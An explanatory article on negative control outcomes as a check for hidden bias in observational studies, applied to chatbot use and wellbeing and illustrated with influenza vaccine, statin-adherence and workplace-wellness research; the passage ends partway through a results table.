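# Negative control outcomes in studies of chatbot use, wellbeing and productivity

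## What a negative control outcome is and what it can detect

A negative control outcome is an outcome that a drug, habit or product cannot plausibly affect. Researchers measure it to test a comparison between people who use the product and people who do not. If the two groups differ on this outcome, something other than the product separates them, and it may also explain the difference on the outcome the researchers care about. Epidemiologists use the method mainly in studies of drugs and vaccines. Economists run the same check and call it a placebo outcome.

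Over a billion people use generative AI, meaning software that produces text or images on request, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). The quickest way to study whether it changes how they feel and how much they get done is to ask them. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults across 50 US states and linked generative AI use to depressive symptoms. Other surveys ask workers how much time the software saves them. Nobody assigned these respondents to use a chatbot, so the users may have differed from everyone else before they started, which is the problem that negative control outcomes address. As of December 2026, no study of chatbot use and wellbeing appears to have reported a negative control outcome, although two lines of research on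 AI and productivity include such checks.

### How users come to differ from non-users

Suppose researchers survey a few thousand adults and find that daily chatbot users score 0.15 standard deviations (SD) higher on a wellbeing scale than people who never use chatbots. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread across people, and dividing a difference by it lets researchers compare gaps on scales with different units. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.15 SD is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, which is small. Chatbot use may have caused the difference, but several other factors could also explain it.

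One of them is confounding, which happens when a third factor influences both who uses the chatbot and how they fare. Graduates, for example, use chatbots more than other people do and tend to earn more and have better health. If the survey recorded education, analysts can compare graduates with graduates and remove the part of the gap between users and non-users that education explains. They cannot do this for an unmeasured confounder, a factor the survey did not record, such as conscientiousness, a supportive family or a bad year.

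Reverse causation is a different problem, in which the outcome drives the use. From a survey taken on a single day, researchers cannot tell whether people opened a companion app because they were lonely or became lonely by using it. Asking the same people repeatedly can help establish the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this with more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, the influence seemed to run both ways: isolated people went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, and people who increased their use went on to feel more isolated. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, only the path from disconnection to chatbot use remained. The evidence that lonely people seek out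 chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier, but Folk and Dunn urged caution about both findings because their analyses were exploratory.

Even repeated surveys cannot rule out a hidden third cause. A slow slide into depression could increase someone's isolation in March and their chatbot use in July, or their chatbot use first and their isolation later. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves and other major events to address this problem, but a gradual change in mood would not appear on a list of events.

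The most familiar version of the problem is known in medicine as healthy-user selection. It arises when people who choose to take something up were already healthier, richer or more careful than those who did not. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, a guide to study design, explains that this can make a drug or policy look beneficial when "it is simply the healthy user who deserves the credit". Its leading example is research on flu vaccines for the elderly. Some of the bias can remain even after a careful analysis, so Ajabnoor (2026), in *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, recommends using negative control outcomes to detect it. Chatbots may attract a similar group, since people who are young, curious, well educated and comfortable with new software are more likely to try one and probably had better prospects anyway.

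Distressed-user selection is the bias that also arises when people take up a chatbot because they are already lonely or unwell, which makes the chatbot look harmful. Similarly, people who take antidepressants are more depressed on average than people who do not, because depression is the usual reason for prescribing them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) suggests where to look for this bias. It found no detectable relation between the size of chatbot users' social networks and how intensively they used the chatbot overall. But users with smaller networks were more likely to give companionship as their reason for using it, and they disclosed more about themselves to it. A researcher who records only hours of use would miss this difference, because a student with an essay due and a widower who wants company may log the same hours. A sample that pools the two contains both healthy-user and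 distressed-user selection, which pull the average in opposite directions.

In workplace studies, the equivalent worry is that able and motivated people adopt first. In the worker survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), education, working hours, occupation and motivation all predicted who used the technology. Higher intrinsic work motivation was associated with a probability of adoption about 6 percentage points higher (standard error 2 points). Among adopters, the more motivated also reported saving about one percentage point more time, though that estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.6). Gender gaps in adoption persisted after controlling for occupation, income and education, so those traits did not fully explain who adopted. Few company datasets measure motivation, so an analyst who uses one without it to compare the output of adopters and non-adopters will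 credit the software with output that motivated workers would have produced anyway.

The employer can also be a confounder. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, reviews Danish evidence that college-educated workers in exposed occupations (those whose tasks the technology could plausibly do) are substantially more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and that adoption rises when employers provide the tools and promote them. These firms may also be better managed or faster growing than others. Across the worker-level studies the paper cites, older workers adopt less.

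Random assignment deals with all of this because it doesn't depend on anyone's motivation or mood. When people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, researchers can look for the effects of an unrecorded trait on another outcome.

### Two conditions

Epidemiologists took the term "negative control" from the laboratory, and Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised it among them with a 2010 paper, *Negative Controls: A Tool for Detecting Confounding and Bias in Observational Studies*. A biologist testing whether a compound kills bacteria will also prepare a dish that gets the same liquid, handling and incubator, but no compound. If the bacteria die there too, something else is killing them, perhaps a contaminated flask. The biologist can also neutralise the active ingredient, or look for an effect that the compound could not have. Any apparent effect under those conditions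 must come from a flaw in the experiment.

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen extended this to studies in which nobody controls who gets what. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning further back, to specificity, one of the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed for judging whether an association is causal. A real cause tends to produce particular effects, so a habit that seems to improve everything, including things it has no way of improving, is more likely to be a marker of the sort of person who has it than a cause.

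A negative control outcome replaces the outcome being studied with one that the exposure (here, chatbot use) cannot plausibly affect, but that the same hidden differences between people would affect. A negative control exposure replaces the exposure with one that cannot plausibly affect the outcome, but that similar people take up. For example, suppose the wellbeing survey also asked whether respondents own a smart thermostat, which does not treat depression. If thermostat owners report fewer depressive symptoms than other people by about as much as chatbot users do, then prosperous early adopters of gadgets are probably just less depressed. Economists speak of placebo outcomes and placebo treatments, which Rohde and Hazlett (2023) describe as the same ideas in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*.

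A negative control outcome must meet two conditions. The exposure must have no effect on it, direct or indirect. It must also be affected by the same unmeasured traits that bias the comparison of interest. This second condition is called U-comparability (U is the usual symbol for unmeasured variables) or, more plainly, the shared-confounder condition.

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) states the conditions in the formal notation of causal inference. N(1) is the value the control would take if a given person used the chatbot, and N(0) is the value if the same person did not. The first condition is that N(1) = N(0) for everybody. The second condition involves U, the set of hidden traits that accounts for all the confounding between chatbot use and wellbeing. Among people who share the same U, use and the control must be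 unrelated, so that any association between them in the whole sample comes through U. The control must also vary with U, or it could not detect the confounding.

A negative control outcome must be unaffected by chatbot use but sensitive to the bias being tested for, and these conditions are often hard to meet together. Adult height meets the first because chatbots can't change it. But loneliness and work motivation have almost no bearing on height either, so lonely users and contented non-users would be about equally tall, and the check would miss even a large bias. Sleep is sensitive to the selection of distressed users, because lonely and anxious people sleep badly. But talking to a companion app until two in the morning also harms sleep, so chatbot use can affect the control. Some variables come closer to meeting both conditions, such as a person's wellbeing before they started using the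 chatbot.

Researchers can often defend the first condition using common sense or earlier experiments. The second is harder to defend because it concerns unmeasured traits, and Bots and colleagues regard it as impossible to verify. They cite a review of 184 drug studies that used negative controls. Of these studies, 43.5% did not specify which bias the control was meant to address, and only 4.3% gave a reason for believing that the control and the variable of interest shared that bias.

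### The size of a false effect

A little algebra shows how selection creates a false effect and how the control picks it up. Let A be 1 for a chatbot user and 0 for a non-user. Let U be a hidden trait, say a settled and optimistic temperament, measured in SD. Leaving chance aside, suppose wellbeing Y depends on chatbot use and on the trait, while the control N depends on the trait alone:

Y = bA + gU

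N = dU

Let b be the true effect of the chatbot, which is what we want to know. The trait affects wellbeing with strength g and the control outcome with strength d, and users exceed non-users on the trait by an average of a.

Subtracting the average wellbeing of non-users from that of users gives a raw wellbeing gap of b + ga. The term bA contributes b because A is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and the term gU contributes g times the difference in the trait, which is ga. The same subtraction gives a raw control gap of da. The researcher observes only the sum b + ga and cannot separate its two parts. The second part, ga, is the bias, which is zero if users do not differ from non-users on the trait or if the trait has no influence on wellbeing.

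In this example, a = 0.5, g = 0.3, d = 0.4 and b = 0. Users are half an SD more settled than non-users, the trait matters moderately for wellbeing and a little more for the control, and the chatbot has no effect. The control gap is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 SD. The wellbeing gap is 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 SD, none of it caused by the chatbot. This is the survey result from earlier, and without the control a reader would have no sign that the wellbeing gap was misleading.

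The ratio of the two biases is ga/da, which simplifies to g/d because the difference a cancels, and equals 0.75 in the example. Rohde and Hazlett, who build their method on this ratio and label it m, obtain the same cancellation in a more general linear model. The control gap therefore reflects how strongly people selected themselves into chatbot use, but converting it into a bias on wellbeing takes a further assumption about how the trait affects one outcome relative to the other, because the ratio can't be estimated from the data. Many methods assume a ratio of exactly one, which Rohde and Hazlett doubt that investigators can usually defend. In the example, subtracting the control gap from the wellbeing gap would make a chatbot with no effect on wellbeing look slightly harmful.

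Changing the inputs shows roughly what the two gaps can and cannot distinguish. Unless the table lists other values, g = 0.3 and d = 0.4.

| Situation | True effect b | Trait difference a | Wellbeing gap (SD) | Control gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, useless chatbot | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Helpful chatbot, no selection | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Harmful chatbot, selection hides the harm | −0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
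| Selection, useless chatbot, insensitive control (d = 0.05) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Helpful chatbot, no selection, chatbot also shifts the control by 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

When both conditions hold, the control distinguishes the useless chatbot from the helpful one, although both show the same wellbeing gap. It also indicates a problem in the case of the harmful chatbot, where the main result is a reassuring zero and most researchers would have stopped looking.

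Each of the last two situations violates one of the conditions. If the control is insensitive, a useless chatbot looks almost exactly like a helpful one. If the chatbot affects the control, a helpful chatbot produces the same two numbers as a useless chatbot with heavy selection, and a researcher who trusted the control would dismiss a real benefit. No statistical test on these two gaps can tell the cases apart, so the conclusion depends on the argument that the conditions hold.

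If U is loneliness, then g is negative and the same arithmetic gives a false wellbeing gap of −0.15 SD. Bots and colleagues therefore want researchers to write down beforehand which bias they suspect and which way it should move the control. Researchers who suspect that chatbot users were healthier to begin with should expect the control to favour the chatbot group, and those who suspect that users were more distressed should expect the reverse. If the control moves the other way, the bias is not the one they suspected.

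### Reading the result

A difference between users and non-users on the control outcome shows that the comparison is biased for that outcome. Whether it is equally biased for wellbeing depends on the shared-confounder condition. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) argue in *Negative controls* that a control can show bias when the main comparison has none, and can show none when the main comparison is biased. Suppose the control were the number of apps a person installed last month. Enthusiasm for gadgets would lead people both to use chatbots and to install more apps, producing a large difference on the control, but it would have little effect on mood. Even if a confounder affects both outcomes, its effect on wellbeing may be too small to matter.

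In most cases, a gap on a well-chosen control should count heavily against a causal reading of the main result. The researchers have found an "effect" on something the chatbot could not have changed, even after adjusting for everything they had, so they need to explain why the same flaw would not affect their main result. The control analysis has to use the same method, adjustments and sample as the main one, because it tests for whatever bias those adjustments left behind. If a raw gap on the control disappears after adjusting for age and education, that is mildly good news, since the adjustment removed at least one visible sign of selection.

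A control with no gap is harder to interpret and easier to over-read. It reassures only if the control is sensitive to the hidden trait and the sample is large enough to reveal a gap of the size that matters. Researchers usually address the second condition with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. With 100 users and 100 non-users, an estimated control gap of 0.20 SD has an interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero and could be misreported as "no difference". With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.29, which excludes zero and reveals the bias. How much an apparently clean control reassures therefore depends on how large a gap its interval still allows. If that gap would imply a bias on wellbeing as large as the reported effect, the control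 can't rule out bias as the explanation. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result.

A negative control can miss bias when two biases cancel on the control but not on wellbeing, and a larger sample does not fix this. The danger is realistic for chatbots, which seem to attract both well-off and lonely people. Suppose users exceed non-users by 0.4 SD on both prosperity and loneliness, and the control outcome rises by 0.3 SD for each SD of prosperity and falls by 0.3 SD for each SD of loneliness. The control gap is then 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. If wellbeing rises by only 0.1 SD for each SD of prosperity and falls by 0.5 SD for each SD of loneliness, its gap is 0.04 − 0.20 = −0.16 SD. A harmless chatbot would appear to reduce wellbeing, even though the negative control showed no gap. Analysing people who use chatbots for company separately from those who use them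 for work would help, because each group is more likely to be subject to only one kind of selection.

Flaws other than confounding can also produce a gap. Most of these surveys rely on self-reports, and some respondents tick high numbers on every question, whether from carelessness or habit. They will report heavy chatbot use and many symptoms, so the two will correlate although neither answer means much. A control question in the same format would detect this, since these respondents would tick a high number there too. Recruitment can also create a correlation. Like many survey researchers, Perlis and colleagues used an internet panel that was not a random sample of the population. If heavy chatbot use and low mood both make people more likely to join such a panel, the two will correlate within it even if they are unrelated outside it. A control outcome can detect this too, provided that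 it affects who joins in the same way as mood does. However, researchers cannot determine from the control outcome which of these flaws produced the gap.

Negative control outcomes cannot detect some errors. If people misremember how often they use a chatbot, some users are counted as non-users and vice versa, which makes the two groups more alike. When these mistakes are random, every difference between the groups shrinks by the same proportion. A true wellbeing effect of 0.15 SD might show up as 0.09, while a difference of zero on the control outcome stays at zero, so the study passes the check but still underestimates the effect. For errors of this kind, Bots and colleagues suggest a positive control, which is an outcome that the exposure is already known to change. If the study fails to find that effect at roughly its expected size, it would probably have missed an effect on wellbeing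 too.

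## Influenza vaccines and statins: how medicine found healthy-user selection

Epidemiologists suspected healthy-user selection for years before they had much direct evidence of it. Two teams found such evidence by studying outcomes that the treatment could not plausibly affect. One counted deaths among older people before the influenza season began, and the other counted car crashes and workplace injuries among people taking statins.

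### Deaths before the season

Most high-income countries aim influenza vaccination at people aged 65 and over. Few randomised trials had enrolled people that old, so the evidence that the vaccine reduced deaths among them came mostly from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Many of these studies estimated that the vaccine halved winter deaths from all causes. Simonsen, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people*, pointed out that this was about ten times influenza's share of winter deaths. A vaccine cannot prevent more influenza deaths than there are, so something else had to explain most of the difference in deaths.

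Lisa Jackson, Michael Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people outside the influenza season, when there was no influenza for the vaccine to prevent, as well as during it. They followed 72,527 members of a Seattle health plan, all aged 65 or over, across eight years. For each year, they counted deaths from any cause and hospital admissions for pneumonia or influenza before, during and after the season.

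The vaccine works by preventing influenza infection, so it has almost nothing to prevent in the weeks between the injection and the arrival of the virus. Lisa Jackson told ReachMD that in this period "the vaccine itself is not doing anything". If vaccinated and unvaccinated people were otherwise alike, they should die at the same rate in those weeks, so death before the season is a negative control outcome. The table gives relative risks (the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people) with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

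| Period | Death from any cause | Admission for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated seniors had a 61% lower risk of death than unvaccinated seniors before the influenza season and a 44% lower risk during it. If the vaccine had caused the winter difference, the difference should have appeared when the virus arrived and disappeared when it left. Instead, it was largest before the season and shrank from then on. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy seniors were more likely to get the vaccine, and that a bias as large as the one before the season could account for the entire winter association.

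After the influenza season, the confidence interval for pneumonia admissions includes 1, so a researcher who had checked only those months could have concluded that the comparison was unbiased. Several earlier teams had been reassured by finding little apparent protection in summer.

### Why adjustment made the gap larger

Jackson and colleagues then made the usual adjustment for illnesses in people's medical records. The estimates moved further from 1 in all three periods. For the winter months, the relative risk fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for death and from 0.82 to 0.71 for pneumonia admission, according to figures collected in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015).

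This happened because the vaccinated group had more recorded illness. Doctors urge the vaccine on patients with heart or lung disease, which creates a bias that epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Adjusting for recorded illness makes the vaccinated group's survival look even better. But diagnosis codes contain little information about frailty, such as whether someone can still walk unaided or has only weeks to live. The adjustment therefore removed a bias that made the vaccine look worse, but not the one that made it look better. Without the pre-season figures, a careful analyst would probably have found the larger estimate reassuring.

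Better data on frailty can reduce healthy-user bias. Remschmidt and colleagues describe a study of about 26,000 older people in Ontario whose survey answers covered daily functioning as well as illness. Adding illnesses to the model moved the vaccine estimate away from 1, and adding measures of functioning moved it back towards 1. The vaccine still appeared beneficial outside the influenza season.

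Michael Jackson and colleagues went further in 2008 by using the pre-season gap to judge whether their adjustment was good enough. MDedge reported that vaccinated people initially had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the season, and that this gap nearly vanished once the team accounted for frail and sick seniors. The winter odds ratio from this approach was 0.92 (interval 0.77 to 1.10), which is compatible with either no effect on pneumonia or a modest benefit.

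### The replies

Hak, Hoes and colleagues replied in the same year with *Benefits of influenza vaccine in US elderly* (2006). Their co-author Kristin Nichol had found large benefits in her own studies. Remschmidt and colleagues summarise two of the paper's arguments. First, some influenza circulates in the months on either side of the official season, so the vaccine could prevent a few deaths then too. Second, influenza can hasten deaths that happen months after the infection, which might explain part of the gap after the season. Neither argument explains why the gap was larger before the season than in the middle of it, because less virus should mean less benefit.

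A very small group of frail, unvaccinated people is enough to make a useless vaccine appear to prevent deaths, so the bias can arise even if, as Nichol later objected, frail and disabled people often do get vaccinated. In a made-up example, 200 of 10,000 unvaccinated people and 20 of 10,000 vaccinated people are close to death. In each period, half of those close to death die, along with 0.5% of everyone else, and the vaccine has no effect. In the first period, 149 unvaccinated people and 60 vaccinated people die, a relative risk of 0.40. Because many of those close to death have then died, the relative risk rises to 0.55 in the second period and 0.70 in the third. These results are close to the 0.39, 0.56 and 0.74 that Jackson and colleagues observed. The pattern would still appear if the other 98% of the unvaccinated group were in better health than the vaccinated group.

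The example also shows that total deaths are a poor measure of the vaccine's effect. If influenza causes about one winter death in twenty, a perfect vaccine would lower the middle ratio from 0.55 to about 0.52. Slightly more dying people in the unvaccinated group would lower it by the same amount.

Nichol and colleagues made their fullest defence in *Effectiveness of influenza vaccine in the community-dwelling elderly* (2007), a year after the Jackson paper. They pooled data on 18 groups of older people from three health plans, covering the influenza seasons of the 1990s, and again found fewer hospital admissions and deaths among the vaccinated. They also calculated how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to erase the benefit on deaths, and judged one that strong unlikely. In the Relias Media article *Elderly flu shots*, Nichol called the findings "very robust", while Lone Simonsen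 reported "profound bias" in all four indicators that the critics had examined.

Calculations like Nichol's are useful, but they depend on the researcher's sense of which confounders are likely. The pre-season gap is evidence about the confounder itself, and it was large. Later work by other groups mostly supported the critics. In *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, Hottes and colleagues (2011) analysed records of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba and found higher apparent effectiveness before the season than during it. As in Seattle, adjusting for recorded traits raised the estimates.

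Wong and colleagues, whose study Remschmidt and colleagues also review, used an instrumental variable in records from more than a million Ontarians. An instrumental variable changes people's chance of vaccination without otherwise affecting their health, so it sorts them somewhat as a lottery would. With this method, the apparent off-season benefit of vaccination disappeared. If the benefit had been real protection against stray influenza, it should have survived the change of method.

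### Where the dispute stands

Remschmidt and colleagues looked for every study that reported vaccine effects both in and out of season. Of the 23 they found, nine showed a statistically significant "effect" outside the season after adjustment. Nine is probably an undercount, because the reviewers used the post-season figure whenever a study reported several off-season figures, and in Seattle the gap had shrunk by then. They recommended that researchers stop using administrative records and broad outcomes such as death from any cause to measure the effects of influenza vaccination. But because confounding by indication biases estimates in the opposite direction to healthy-user selection, they did not think anyone could tell whether a given adjusted estimate was too high or too low.

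Researchers working on other vaccines now tend to treat the selection as established. A 2026 analysis of vaccination against respiratory syncytial virus, *Association of RSV Vaccination With Clinical Outcomes in Older Adults*, describes it as "repeatedly demonstrated" for influenza and warns that the same bias may affect its own results, since it had no data on frailty. Studies of COVID-19 vaccines have made the check part of their design. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* found that deaths from any cause were less than half as common among vaccinated older people, with the largest difference early on. *COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness Against Mortality in the Omicron Period* found a similar pattern in American records, where selection was strongest soon after doses became available. In a study of several European countries, Humphreys and colleagues (2026)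 used deaths unrelated to COVID-19 as their control, which is cleaner than counting all deaths because the vaccine prevents some deaths from COVID-19.

The older approach is still in use. *Effect of Current-Season-Only Versus Continuous Two-Season Influenza Vaccination on Mortality* (2025) used records on 880,119 people aged 65 or over in Shenzhen, matched vaccinated people to similar unvaccinated ones, and reported that influenza vaccination cut deaths from all causes by 39% in one season and 55% in the next. Influenza causes far fewer than half of all deaths at that age, so Simonsen's objection applies to these figures as it did to those of the 1990s. The direction of selection also varies by place. *Real-World Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination Against Medically Attended Influenza and Severe Outcomes* found that vaccinated people in Yichang, another Chinese city, had more chronic disease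 and used more health care than the unvaccinated, and suggested that confounding by indication described them better than a simple healthy-user effect.

To measure the vaccine's effect, researchers have mostly turned to narrower outcomes or to randomisation. *Influenza Vaccine and Associated Infection and Death in California, 2024 to 2025* (Zhu, 2026) linked test results and immunisation records for 1.1 million people. Vaccinated people were 40% less likely to have laboratory-confirmed influenza. Among infected people aged 65 or over, the vaccinated were 29% less likely to die of influenza-related causes. The infection result is much more plausible than a halving of all deaths. Frailty could still inflate the 29% figure, because frail people are also more likely to die once infected.

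At a meeting described in *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* (2026), Joshua Nealon of the vaccine maker Sanofi said that bias and poor reproducibility left observational evidence on severe outcomes too weak to change policy much. He presented a randomised alternative, in which investigators assigned older adults to a high-dose or a standard vaccine and followed them through national health registries. The Danish trial DANFLU-2 randomised 332,438 people in this way (reviewed in *Vaccine Clinical Trials*, 2026). But everyone in it received an influenza vaccine, so it cannot show how many deaths the standard vaccine prevents compared with none. A placebo-controlled trial could, but one expert told CIDRAP for *Fresh doubts, new support for flu shots for seniors* that doctors can ethically give older people a placebo only if they don't know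 whether the vaccine works. Few researchers now dispute that the bias exists, but they still disagree about how many lives the vaccine saves among older people.

### Statins and car crashes

Randomised trials have shown that statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent heart attacks. Observational studies had also linked them to less hip fracture, Alzheimer's disease, sepsis and cancer, a list broad enough to suggest that people who take statins might differ from those who don't in other ways. *Statin Adherence and Risk of Accidents* (Dormuth, Patrick and colleagues, 2009) examined whether, among 141,086 people in British Columbia who had started a statin, those who kept taking it had fewer accidents.

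Everyone in the study had chosen to start treatment, so the researchers compared patients who stuck with it to patients who did not. They classed 114,612 people as more adherent because pharmacies had dispensed them at least 120 days' supply in the first year, and the other 26,474 as less adherent. They left out people with known heart disease or diabetes, who have stronger reasons to keep taking the drug. They followed both groups for an average of nearly five years from the end of that first year, using provincial records that included medical claims billed to the public car insurer and the workers' compensation board.

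The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which an event occurs in two groups. A ratio of 0.75 means that the event rate was one quarter lower among the more adherent patients. The ratios are adjusted for age, sex, recorded illness and earlier use of health care.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accident | 0.75 (0.72–0.79) |
| Workplace accident | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) |
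| Any accident or injury | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Dental problem | 0.76 (0.72–0.81) |
| Test for hidden blood in stool | 1.21 (1.18–1.24) |
| Heart attack | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |

Patients who took their statins regularly had fewer car accidents, workplace injuries and dental problems than those who took them less regularly, and were more likely to have screening tests. The drop in heart attacks, which statins do prevent, was hardly larger than the drop in car accidents. Dormuth and colleagues took this as evidence that people who take their tablets also look after themselves in other ways, such as wearing seat belts, drinking less and exercising. They noted that medical databases record little of this behavior. They estimated that the effect usually amounts to about a 15% lower risk, and warned against trusting observational studies that find moderate benefits from preventive drugs.

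Some studies had suggested that statins protect thinking, which might make patients safer drivers. Dormuth and colleagues thought the difference in accident rates was too large to explain this way, especially at work, where people are younger. They had no reliable data on income, but adherent patients used more screening even though most of it is free in the province, which makes income a less likely explanation. Malignant melanoma, the one disease that was more common among adherent patients (hazard ratio 1.23), also fits healthy-user selection, because people who visit a dermatologist are more likely to be diagnosed.

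The workplace figure deserves some caution because adherent patients were almost three years older on average, and retired people cannot have accidents at work. The researchers compared people within age bands, which deals with much of this problem, but they did not adjust for employment. The evidence is convincing mainly because so many unrelated outcomes differed in the direction expected if adherent patients were more careful.

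### Frailty and carefulness

The vaccine control gives stronger evidence about the size of the bias than the statin control, because Jackson and colleagues measured the outcome they cared about, death, in the same population a little earlier. Whatever made unvaccinated people more likely to die in the autumn was still present in January, though weaker, so the shared-confounder condition needs little argument. It also needs little argument when the control outcome is a person's wellbeing before they started using a chatbot. However, the gap in wellbeing between future users and non-users may also fade by itself, since a bad month that leads someone to try a companion app can pass whether or not the app helps.

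Car crashes and heart attacks are linked only through a general trait, caution. A cautious person drives more slowly and may also smoke less, but caution need not lower both risks by the same proportion. If an analyst used the accident figures to correct the heart attack result for selection, the answer would depend heavily on which accidents the analyst picked. Dividing the heart attack ratio of 0.72 by the car accident ratio of 0.75 gives 0.96, a benefit of about 4% from the drug. Dividing by 0.85, the ratio for all accidents, gives a benefit of about 15%.

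A control outcome that reflects a general trait can also miss the selection that matters. Car crashes would have been a poor control for the influenza studies, because people too ill to get to a vaccination clinic are usually too ill to drive. Unvaccinated people who were dying would have had few crashes, so the check could have found no bias, or even bias in the wrong direction.

*Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine* compared three influenza vaccines in the United States, using hospital admissions involving injury or trauma as a negative control outcome. The rates were similar for the adjuvanted vaccine, which contains an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and the high-dose vaccine. Compared with an ordinary vaccine, however, the adjuvanted one seemed to prevent injuries. No influenza vaccine should do that to any noticeable extent, so there is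 good reason to suspect selection in the second comparison.

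## The Illinois workplace wellness study: selection measured against a randomised trial

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports both randomised and observational results for one group of employees, so the two can be compared to estimate how much of the apparent benefit came from selection. The vaccine and statin researchers could not say exactly how much did, because they had no randomised trial in the same people.

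Workplace wellness programmes offer employees health checks, advice and classes, often with small rewards for taking part. They cover more than 50 million US workers. Most of the evidence that they work came from comparing employees who joined with employees who did not. Jones and colleagues ran a randomised trial of one programme at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, then reanalysed the data as if the trial had no control group.

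### How the trial worked

In July 2016 the researchers invited 12,459 university employees to fill in a 15-minute survey for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 did. They randomly assigned 3,300 of them to a treatment group, which could join a new programme called iThrive, and the other 1,534 to a control group, which could not.

iThrive began with a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits. Employees who completed both could then take classes in subjects such as tai chi or weight management, or get help to stop smoking. They could do all this in paid time off, and those who finished the whole two-year programme earned between $50 and $650. Nobody had to join. In the first year 56% of the treatment group completed the screening and questionnaire, 27% finished an autumn activity and 22% finished a spring one. "Participants" below means the 56%.

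Most of the outcomes came from records, so they did not depend on survey answers. The university supplied data on pay, promotions, departures and sick leave. Insurance claims showed medical spending for the two-thirds of employees on the most popular health plan. Identity card swipes at the campus gyms gave a count of visits. The researchers also took the published results of a local running event, which includes a marathon, a 10K and a 5K, and matched runners to employees by name, age, sex and hometown.

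### Who joined

The records went back to before iThrive existed, so they show how participants already differed from the invited employees who stayed out. In the 13 months before the programme, their health plan spent $115 a month less on participants, when average spending was $479. Participants were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have run in the local races in the previous three years, when 11.8% of the treatment group had done so. They also went to the gym about two more times a year, when the average was 6.8 visits. iThrive could not have caused these differences, so past spending, races and gym visits all served as negative control outcomes, although Jones and colleagues do not use the term.

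Participants were less likely than non-participants to have very large medical bills, but also less likely to have had no medical spending, so they were not simply the healthiest employees. They were less likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of staff, had taken about half a day more sick leave a year, and were 5.8 percentage points less likely to work more than 50 hours a week. Jones and colleagues suggest that less productive employees may find it easier to spare the time. An analyst who knew only about the gym visits might have assumed that participants were more productive, and so corrected a productivity estimate in the wrong direction.

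Employees had already selected themselves once before anyone heard of iThrive, by completing the first survey or not. The 7,625 who never completed it had higher medical spending than those who did, and a smaller share of them had run in the races.

### Two estimates from the same employees

For the ordinary comparison, Jones and colleagues used only the treatment group and subtracted the first-year results of non-participants from those of participants. They then repeated this, adjusting for variables that a statistical procedure chose from a long list that included age, sex, pay, health, smoking and the previous value of the outcome.

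For the randomised estimate, the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone in the control group, whether or not the invited employees joined. Because 44% of the invited group did not take part, this difference understates the effect on a participant, so the researchers in effect divided it by the share who did. For example, invited employees made 0.06 fewer gym visits a year than the control group, which is 0.11 fewer per participant (0.06 divided by 0.56). The division is valid only if the invitation had no effect on people who turned it down. The random invitation is an instrumental variable, the kind of tool that the Ontario vaccine researchers had to find in existing records.

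The table gives the first-year estimates per participant, with standard errors in brackets. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors.

| Outcome | Randomised | Randomised, adjusted | Participants minus non-participants | Participants minus non-participants, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending ($ a month) | 18 (79) | 52 (59) | −137 (69) | −104 (62) |
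| Gym visits a year | −0.1 (1.3) | 0.8 (0.7) | 3.5 (0.8) | 2.2 (0.4) |
| Ran in the 2017 races (points) | 0.3 (1.4) | −1.1 (1.1) | 5.9 (0.8) | 2.4 (0.6) |
| Left the job (points) | −2.2 (1.8) | −2.3 (1.7) | −8.0 (1.1) | −6.3 (1.1) |
| Ever had a health screening (points) | 6.0 (1.4) | 5.6 (1.2) | 7.3 (1.1) | 6.1 (0.9) |
| Thinks managers prioritise health and safety (points) | 8.7 (2.3) | 7.7 (2.1) | −0.4 (1.7) | −0.7 (1.6) |

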